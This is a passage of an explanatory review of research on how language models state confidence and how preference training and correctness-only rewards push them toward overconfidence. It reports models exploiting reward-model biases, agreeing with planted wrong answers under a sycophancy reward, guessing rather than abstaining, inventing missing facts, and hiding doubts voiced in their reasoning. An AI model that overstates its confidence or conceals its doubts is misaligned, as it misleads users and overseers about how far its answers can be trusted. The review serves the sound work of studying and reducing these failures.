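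Three of the four options are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve these averages. To test whether the effect depended on listing the options, the researchers repeated the comparison on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, and MMLU with its options removed, where the model judged a single answer to each question. When the answer was presented as the user's, average ECE fell by 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the question set and method, so the improvement is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

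It is less clear whether the remedy helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper reports ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, all of which can improve just because confidence falls. Xiong and colleagues provide some related evidence. They had a model judge a "possible answer" in a separate conversation. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, this one gave the most consistent improvement over simply asking for its confidence, but AUROC remained low with every prompt.

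### The same answer after a different prompt

The prompt also affects token-probability confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. They used the single-guess prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* to get an answer and a stated probability. They kept both fixed and calculated the length-normalized token probability of that answer after different prompts.

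| Measure | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probabilities did after the bare question, but worse than they did after the original prompt. Switching prompts changed which measure had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the difference was statistically clear after both prompts. It also changed which measure had the better ECE in 8 combinations.

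The two token-probability scores have almost the same average ECE, but their errors are mostly in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, and it was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, and it was too high in all 20. A researcher could therefore describe the same model as underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the prompt.

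The main cause seems to be the instruction to give a short answer. Given only the question, a model may be likely to begin with "The third president was", leaving little probability for "Thomas Jefferson" as the first words. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability had little further effect on the ranking. This resembles the uncertainty about format that He and colleagues separated from uncertainty about the answer. Format matters less when the answer is a single letter. In a multiple-choice version of the test, which measure had the better AUROC never changed, and ECE changed little for four of the five models.

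Stated confidence also has a weakness, because it can look reasonable on average and still be of little use for checking a particular answer. Kim and Kang gave each model an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the reference answer received just 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model, and in 46% of the pairs both received the same value. Stated confidence also depended on spelling. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form.

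### Why the findings differ

Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with sampling confidence in the same post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used a single measure to compare base models with post-trained ones. Both findings can be true, because post-training could worsen the calibration of verbalized confidence and still leave it better calibrated than sampling confidence.

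GPT-4's single-guess ECE on TriviaQA was 0.024, while the average ECE for percentages on MMLU was 0.608. Much of the difference probably comes from which answers the researchers scored. Suppose a model is right on 75% of four-option questions and states 90% confidence in any answer it is asked about. If an evaluator scores only the answer the model chose, its ECE is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If the evaluator scores all four options, only a quarter of them are right, and ECE becomes 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Because the second test includes answers the model would never have given, it is a good test of whether a model can reject wrong answers but a poor estimate of how far a user can trust the model's stated confidence in its own answer.

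Tian and colleagues used whatever probability the model wrote. For the MMLU test, the researchers instead calculated the model's log-probability of writing each whole percentage from 0 to 100, subtracted the log-probability of that percentage without the question, and chose the percentage with the highest result. This corrects for the model's general preference for certain numbers, but the chosen percentage may differ from the one a user would see.

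The question format may also matter. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, the models had to produce an answer, while in the main MMLU test all four options were in the prompt. The ownership effect also appeared in the tests without options, but the only result given for those tests is the difference between the two ways of presenting an answer, so they do not show how well calibrated the models were overall.

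The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement too. Tian and colleagues found the most consistent benefits in closed models and mixed results for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Kim and Kang used the same single-guess prompt with free-text answers and scored only the answer the model gave, yet the stated probabilities of their smaller open models had an average ECE of 0.433. On average, those models stated 0.91 when they were right and 0.81 when they were wrong. They answered only about half the questions correctly, even without the difficult TruthfulQA set. Verbalized confidence can therefore be poorly calibrated even when models don't rate every option. Researchers would need to run both designs on the same models to measure how much each difference matters.

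### Which measure to use

The best choice depends on what a developer can observe and how the confidence will be used. Users normally see only the text, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that token probabilities remain important for analysing models, for training, and for systems that answer only when confidence is high enough. A product may need both its text and its token probabilities to be well calibrated.

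A developer who can see only the model's text and make only one query should ask for several guesses with a probability for each. The evidence for this prompt is better than for asking about a single guess, although most of it comes from models released in 2023. If a second query is possible, the developer can present the answer in a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. Neither method alone makes the probabilities reliable, so the developer should first check them against the model's accuracy on a sample of questions with known answers.

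When more compute is available, repeated sampling is the better choice for arithmetic and other tasks that require reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first few samples, while compute rises in proportion to the number of samples. They recommend asking for several guesses in each sample and combining the samples by weighting or ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that better prompts do not consistently remove overconfidence and that combining sampling with verbalized confidence can help. However, sampling does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, which becomes more likely when post-training concentrates probability on one answer.

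Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case when token probabilities are available, because the developer can read the probability of each answer letter directly. For short written answers, Kim and Kang advise reading the probability after the same prompt that produced the answer. When they transferred corrections between the bare question and the original prompt, Brier scores were 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with corrections fitted to the right prompt, so a correction should be used only with the prompt it was fitted to. After a chain of thought, agreement between separate attempts is more informative than the probability of the final answer.

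Kim and Kang found that models gave higher token probabilities to answers they had generated after the same prompt than to answers from elsewhere. A probability cutoff that works for a model's own answers could therefore reject too many correct answers from a person or another model. Developers should set the cutoff using answers from the same source as those the system will check.

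## Experiments on reward models that favour confident answers

Training on any reward can sharpen a model's probabilities, even if the reward depends only on correctness. Preference training may also cause overconfidence by rewarding responses that sound sure. If people prefer such responses, a reward model fitted to their choices will score them higher, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to sound sure. This would mainly affect verbalized confidence. Researchers have looked for this preference in human raters, in reward models and in the language models trained with them.

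### How raters judge hedged and assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

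The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of response, but they missed more in assertive ones. They marked more errors in the cautious responses than in responses written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Tone therefore seems to have affected the crowdworkers' judgement of accuracy.

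The evidence about overall quality is less clear. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell which influenced the other. In another test, raters marked responses written for a different prompt as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression can evidently lower other ratings, so people may also rate good responses as more assertive. The cautious responses may also have been less useful, since the models were told to write as if unfamiliar with the topic.

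Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in four datasets of compared responses used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". They then had the reward model score 30 common openings, such as "I think it's", as responses to questions about capital cities.

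| Wording | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Neither | – | – | 4.03 |

Hedges and expressions of certainty were both slightly more common in the rejected responses. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 8% less often than those expressing certainty and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain responses 9% more often than those expressing certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of explicit certainty. These differences are small and could partly reflect the content of the responses, because people and models may hedge more when their answer is poor.

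The reward model's scores differed much more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that about 99.7% of raters prefer the plain one. Real pairs of responses differ in many ways besides wording, which may hide some of the raters' bias. But the scores come from one reward model and one type of question, so they are weak evidence about the size of the bias in general.

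A reward model that favours plain statements can still make users overconfident in the language model. In a trivia game with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues showed participants only the beginning of an AI system's answer and asked whether they would rely on it. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the system's answer began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

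Those hedges can be useful. When the researchers asked nine deployed models to answer MMLU questions, usually with an instruction to express certainty or explain their reasoning, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The base and SFT versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The same reversal appeared between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2. This is consistent with a reward that penalizes hedges, although released versions of a model can also differ in other parts of their training.

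### Adding random confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models more directly by changing only the confidence stated at the end of a response. They used RewardBench, a test set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better response (the "chosen" one) and a worse one (the "rejected" one). They added an instruction asking for a confidence from 0 to 10, then ended each response with a random low score from 0 to 3 or a random high score from 7 to 10. There were four conditions:

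- The original responses, without the instruction or any scores.
- The chosen response with a low score against the rejected response with a high score.
- The same chosen response with a high score and with a low score.
- The same rejected response with a high score and with a low score.

The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are separate reward models. Tulu 2 is a language model trained with DPO, but it can also score responses by how much that training raised their probability.

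| Model | Rejected preferred, no scores | Rejected preferred, with high score against low | High score preferred, same chosen response | High score preferred, same rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 8% | 59% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 17% | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 2 7B, DPO version | 25% | 36% | 60% | 59% |

Preferring high scores on chosen responses is not necessarily a fault, because a good response may deserve a high score. The rejected responses give clearer evidence of bias, because the two separate reward models preferred the high score for almost all of them, even though the text was otherwise identical. Adding misleading scores also made both models prefer the worse response in more than half the pairs. The DPO model had a much weaker bias.

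A rejected response may, however, be accurate but poorly written, in which case high confidence in its accuracy could be justified. The instruction also asked for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, so a low confidence score might look like an admission that the response was unhelpful. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction and kept only the scores, the bias was weaker but still present.

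### Whether the bias reaches the language model

Leng and colleagues also compared released language models before and after preference training. They prompted four models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10: a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO, a Tulu 2 7B model trained with DPO, and the SFT version of each. The SFT models gave a wider range of scores, while the PPO and DPO models gave mostly high ones. The pattern was similar on six question sets.

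They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, starting from an SFT version of each. Ordinary training prompts do not include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high confidence scores has little chance to influence training. The researchers therefore ran PPO a second time with the same reward model but added the request to 25% of the single-turn prompts. Comparing this run with ordinary PPO tests the proposed cause more directly.

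They also tried two fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, using the same mixture of prompts. PPO-M retrains the reward model, and PPO-C adjusts the reward during training. The table shows averages of their results on six question sets, each tested with and without chain of thought. The sets were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA, an object-counting task and four professional subjects from MMLU.

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
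|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.369 | 0.560 | 0.585 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.592 | 0.369 | 0.548 | 0.595 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.602 | 0.299 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.597 | 0.324 | 0.568 | 0.597 |

The paper says that models were worse calibrated after ordinary PPO than after SFT, but the table gives little support for this. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Average ECE fell for Llama and did not change for Mistral.

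Higher accuracy probably explains why ECE did not rise with stated confidence. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. For Llama, the sum was 0.94 after SFT and 0.95 after ordinary PPO, so the model may have become slightly more confident while its accuracy improved by more. The SFT models were already very overconfident, so preference training had little room to raise their stated confidence.

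Adding the confidence prompts raised Llama's sum of accuracy and ECE to 0.99 and lowered its AUROC to 0.522, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA with chain of thought, for example, accuracy stayed at about 41% to 42%, while ECE rose from 0.44 after SFT to 0.47 after ordinary PPO and 0.55 after PPO with confidence prompts.

Mistral changed much less, with an average ECE of 0.373 instead of 0.369. This may be because its penalty for drifting from the starting model was five times as strong as Llama's and its learning rate was one-fifth as high. Mistral also had a different reward model, so the results do not show which of these differences mattered. The experiment supports the proposed cause for Llama but gives little evidence of it for Mistral.

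### Retraining the reward model

For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues gave an existing reward model further training on pairs of responses with added confidence scores. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

where R is the reward model's score, c is the chosen response, r is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. The first term is low when the reward model prefers high confidence on the chosen response. The second is low when it prefers low confidence on the rejected one.

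The loss never compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so it relies on what the reward model has already learned about quality. The researchers took response pairs from 12 datasets and, where quality scores were available, kept only pairs whose scores differed widely. They wanted to exclude pairs such as two correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, where the rejected solution would not deserve low confidence.

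After retraining, the Llama 3 reward model preferred the high confidence score for 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%, and for 64% of chosen responses, down from 97%. It therefore linked confidence to quality, but it still preferred the wrong score in more than a third of cases for both kinds of response. When the responses had no scores, it preferred the chosen response 82% of the time, compared with 83% before retraining.

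PPO-M differs from PPO with confidence prompts only in its reward model, so comparing them shows the effect of retraining that model. PPO-M had a lower ECE in all 24 combinations. This is strong evidence that the reward model's treatment of confidence affects what the language model learns to state. It is weaker evidence that the original bias caused the overconfidence, because the new loss, besides removing the bias, rewards low confidence on worse responses, which could correct overconfidence from any source.

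PPO-M had a mixed effect on ranking. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.522 with confidence prompts to 0.564, about the same as after SFT. For Mistral, AUROC rose on most question sets with chain of thought but fell on most without it. Retraining the reward model thus made both models less overconfident, but their confidence did not consistently identify mistakes better than it had before PPO.

### Adjusting the reward

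PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged but removes the stated confidence before scoring a response, so a bias toward high numbers cannot affect the score. It then adjusts the reward according to whether the response scored above or below a running average:

reward = r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the stated confidence, m is the running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w is 2 in the main experiments. After each batch of responses, m becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average score.

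Suppose the running average is 0.4 and an answer scores 1.0. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, the reward is

1.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.48

If the model states a confidence of 0.1 instead, the reward is 0.52. For an answer that scores −0.2, the order reverses: stating 0.9 gives −0.68 and stating 0.1 gives 0.28. The method therefore rewards the model for stating high confidence when its answer scores well and low confidence when it scores badly.

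The formula does not reward an accurate probability, however. The reward is linear in s, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating 1 or 0 unless the expected score equals the running average. Suppose a model expects its answer to score 1.0 with probability 0.7 and −0.2 with probability 0.3. The expected score is 0.64, and the expected reward is 0.736 for stating a confidence of 0.7 but 0.88 for stating 1. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, although this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding. In practice, the KL penalty and the single pass through about 20,000 training prompts limited how far the models could move toward the extremes.

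The formula also compares each answer's score with the average score over all prompts. If the reward model tends to give short factual answers low scores, PPO-C will reward low confidence in them even when they are correct.

PPO-C also had a lower ECE than PPO with confidence prompts in all 24 combinations, but the improvement again came mainly from lower confidence. Leng and colleagues tested different values of the weight w on Llama without chain of thought. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 reduced average ECE from 0.41 to 0.33, while average AUROC stayed at 0.54. Scores on two tests of general assistant ability, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, fell slightly.

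Even the better-calibrated models could be badly overconfident. When Llama trained with PPO-C answered GSM8K questions without writing out its reasoning, it was right only 10% of the time and its ECE was 0.80, so its average stated confidence must have been close to 90%.

With both fixes combined, the average ECE for Llama was 0.359, about the same as with ordinary PPO and much higher than with either fix alone. PPO-C already hides the stated confidence from the reward model, so correcting that model's preference for high confidence should not have been necessary. Retraining the reward model may also have changed how it scores ordinary text, but the experiment does not test this.

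### A version for DPO

The PPO-M loss can also be used without a separate reward model. In DPO, the score of a response is β log(π/π₀), where π is its probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. Leng and colleagues added the two confidence terms to the usual DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − w × [log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) + log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))]

R is now the DPO score. They call the method CDPO, for calibrated DPO, and used it to train released DPO models further. As a control, they trained the same models on the same pairs with ordinary DPO and no confidence scores. The table shows averages over the same question sets and prompts as before.

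| Training | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released DPO model | 0.362 | 0.558 | 0.598 | 0.423 | 0.555 | 0.546 |
| Further ordinary DPO | 0.283 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.418 | 0.559 | 0.544 |
| CDPO | 0.224 | 0.633 | 0.608 | 0.293 | 0.604 | 0.542 |

CDPO reduced ECE and raised AUROC for both models, while accuracy hardly changed compared with the control. The models' confidence scores therefore became more informative as well as lower. One possible reason is that CDPO directly trains the model to write one confidence score instead of another after a given response. With PPO, the model has to sample a useful score before training can reinforce it, and a model that almost always writes 9 or 10 rarely samples a low one.

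The Mistral control also had a much lower ECE than the released model, which shows that preference training does not always worsen the calibration of stated confidence. The effect can depend on the preference data even when the loss stays the same.

### A reward for agreeing with mistakes

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately tried to harm calibration by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on prompts containing a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. A control model received SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

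On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error was 0.097 before training, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after GRPO. The total increase of 0.006 was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the effect implied by the paper's title.

This result does not show that such rewards are harmless. The 95% interval for each ECE was about 0.05 wide, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled responses, and Sahoo suggests that earlier instruction tuning made it resistant. But Sahoo also calls the starting model "raw pretrained", so it is unclear whether it was a true base model.

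The test also measured a different kind of confidence from the one the reward targeted. The reward applied to agreement and wording, but Sahoo calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters on questions without a planted mistake. A model could learn to write "certainly" more often without changing those probabilities, so the result does not contradict the finding that rewards can raise a model's stated confidence.

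### Ordinary prose and larger models

Adding a score such as "Confidence: 9" lets researchers change a response's stated confidence without changing anything else, but such scores are unusual in ordinary conversation. Expressions of certainty in prose may not have the same effect. The OpenAssistant reward model gave higher rewards to plain statements than to statements that began with an expression of certainty, whereas the models tested with numbers gave higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores than to those with low ones. Both results suggest that reward models penalise expressions of doubt, but they don't show that reward models favour every expression of confidence.

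Experiments with stated confidence scores also cannot explain why GPT-4's token probabilities changed after post-training. A reward model can give a higher score to a response that says "Confidence: 9" without affecting how the language model divides its probability between answers A and B. Sharpening explains the change more directly.

Leng and colleagues trained language models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the size of the effect differed between Llama and Mistral even though the models were similarly large. It may depend on the reward model, the KL penalty and how often the training prompts ask for confidence. Developers of the largest systems may use reward models that judge accuracy better, but they may also train for longer, which would give the language model more opportunity to exploit any remaining bias.

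Evidence from larger deployed models is less controlled. Six of the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested expressed certainty significantly more often than they hedged, but the smallest Llama 2 chat model did the opposite, and Claude 2 was more balanced. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality ratings. Cohere's Command 52B, which was also fine-tuned on preference scores, sounded less assertive at the same level of quality. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause, but it suggests that developers can improve rated quality without making a model sound so assertive.

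## Experiments on reasoning models rewarded only for correct answers

In RLVR, a program checks only the final answer, not the tone, so raters who dislike hedging have no influence. But the usual reward can still make a model less likely to say "I don't know", because that response earns the same reward as a wrong answer.

### The incentive to guess

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

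Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply this argument to benchmarks. They find that most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, although developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and the models they release. As an alternative, they suggest choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring each response as follows:

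- 1 for a right answer.
- 0 for abstaining.
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. The 20% guess is now worth −2.2, so the model does better by abstaining. Giving 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

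A single threshold tests only whether a model's confidence is on the correct side of it. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% confident and one that is 99% confident both answer and get the same score. Using many thresholds tests the whole scale. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t, and its answer is right with probability p. With the version that rewards abstaining, its average score over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is

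pq + (1 − q²)/2

which is highest when q = p. This average combines a reward for accuracy with the Brier score.

Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess rather than abstain, but it doesn't directly favour high stated confidence. A model would get the same reward for "3 March, but I'm only 20% sure" as for "3 March" alone.

### Four systems told how errors count

The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* called for benchmarks to change their scoring. The version published in *Nature* adds an experiment on the effect of stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. They tested four systems on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The percentages in the table are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point. The last column comes from a second run in which the prompt told the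 systems to guess if unsure.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 46 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy partly because it declined to answer a third of the questions. When it was told to guess, its accuracy rose nine points. If the first run had deducted one point for each wrong answer, Claude would have scored slightly above GPT-5 and Grok 4.

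The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having each system answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they disagreed. Without a stated rule, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it improved every system's score at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, the systems chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

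Stating the penalty did not make the systems abstain often enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero when they answered only once, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a system gave were right, so it was overconfident when it chose to answer.

The systems also differ in their training, so the experiment does not show that benchmark scoring caused this overconfidence. SimpleQA may also exaggerate it, because its questions were designed to be hard for earlier models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be, so a model that follows a stated rule could still guess too often in ordinary use.

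### Confidence during GRPO training

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports measurements taken during training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, without a KL penalty. They call the starting model a base model, but it was the released Qwen3-8B, run with its thinking mode switched off, and it had already been through post-training.

Average confidence, which the paper defines as the product of the token probabilities over the whole response, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 0.9999, so the researchers may have normalized for length. If so, the increase mainly shows that each token became easier to predict from the text before it, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model was more certain of its answer before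 it began to reason.

The paper's measure of overconfidence error, which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but other measures moved in different directions. The table shows averages of the published results on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Measure | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Verbalized, before | Verbalized, after |
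|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.490 | 0.604 | 0.464 | 0.574 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Two of these values differ from the paper's own averages, which are 0.248 for the token-probability ECE after training and 0.796 for the AUROC before training.

ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, and overconfidence error rose only for token probabilities. That rise is hard to interpret because, by the paper's definition, overconfidence error is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but the published value after training is 0.362, well above the ECE. The value may come from dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number, though the paper doesn't say so.

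Although ECE fell, the model's verbalized confidence probably rose, but by less than its accuracy. The upper limit on its average confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE, rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The drop in AUROC from 0.609 to 0.532 is clearer evidence of harm, because it left verbalized confidence barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Not all the results agree. In additional GRPO runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, ECE fell in nine of ten combinations of model and question set. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks instead, AUROC rose on all three tests. Falling ECE on tasks like the training problems may also make a model seem better calibrated than it is, since Damani and colleagues found that RLVR worsened ECE on new kinds of tasks.

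### Whether the optimum is a single response

The paper explains rising confidence with a proposition that, without a term rewarding variety, any optimal model gives all its probability to one correct response. This is too strong. The objective is the total probability of the correct responses:

J = Σ π(y), over all correct y

If a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, a model that always writes A and a model that writes each half the time both score 1. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* acknowledges in its appendix that any distribution over correct responses is optimal. Its proof shows that some optimal models always give the same response to a problem, but not that all of them do.

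Any collapse onto one correct response must therefore come from the way training reaches the optimum. In a simplified model, each response has its own adjustable score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling. Under plain gradient ascent on J, the score of response y changes at the rate

π(y) × (R(y) − J)

where R(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For correct responses A and B, the difference between their scores grows at the rate (π(A) − π(B)) × (1 − J). The more probable response gains faster, although both earn the same reward.

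Suppose two correct responses, A and B, start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong response starts at 0.4. By the time the wrong response has fallen to 0.01, A has risen to 0.88 and B has fallen to 0.11. A was twice as likely as B at the start and is now about eight times as likely. GRPO may stop earlier, because it makes no further updates from a question once every sampled response to it is correct. In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

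Even complete collapse would not by itself make the model overconfident. A model that gives one correct response with probability 1 is right every time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Training can also reduce the variety of the reasoning without changing the distribution of answers, because different responses can reach the same answer.

The paper therefore needs a second step to explain overconfidence. It argues that a model that has become very decisive on its training problems will also be decisive on similar ones, where a small change in the question may make its answer wrong. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. The sharpening calculated earlier for a correctness reward is a simpler explanation, especially since this GRPO run had no KL penalty to limit it.

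### Questions without an answer

A model that has learned to guess should have particular trouble with questions that have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a medicine prescribed per kilogram to give it. The researchers created more questions with missing facts by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

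The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model avoided a definite answer. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was also lower on mathematics and science questions, where these models should be strongest. In some responses, the models made up the missing information. Developers trained both reasoning models through SFT on reasoning texts written by other models, so the comparison does not directly test a correctness reward.

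Tulu 3 provides a more direct test, because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. In the 8-billion-parameter version, which was trained from the Llama 3.1 base model, SFT and DPO improved abstention in most categories. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply during SFT. RLVR then reduced abstention overall, and results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent. Some reward models penalize hedging, which can teach a model to avoid expressing doubt, but the DPO results suggest that preference data can also teach a model to decline unanswerable questions.

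The Tulu result is the strongest evidence here that rewarding only correct answers reduces abstention, but it comes from a single training recipe. The RLVR stage used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such clear-cut rewards affect how a model handles uncertain questions, but they did not train a comparison model with a reward for abstaining.

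Letting a model reason for longer did not solve the problem. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then made it answer. With longer reasoning, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed about the same on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and worsened on another. Results were similar for R1 Distill and mixed for OpenAI's o1.

The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. Counting these doubts as abstentions raised recall but also caused more false alarms on answerable questions, especially with s1.1, which was trained to write "Wait" and check its work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognize an unsolvable problem without saying so in their answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both reasoning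 and ordinary models, so the final answers also depend on the developer's instructions.

### Better stated confidence in reasoning models

Results on answerable questions look quite different. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They asked each model to reason, answer, assess its confidence and place it in one of ten categories, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Two of the six question sets tested factual knowledge, and four tested mathematics and other reasoning.

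The paper reports better calibration for the reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Six of these are unreliable because the main results for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical, presumably by mistake. The table shows three other pairs on the factual sets, with the instruction-tuned model's value before the reasoning model's.

| Reasoning model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
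|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.769 / 0.782 | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.720 / 0.749 |
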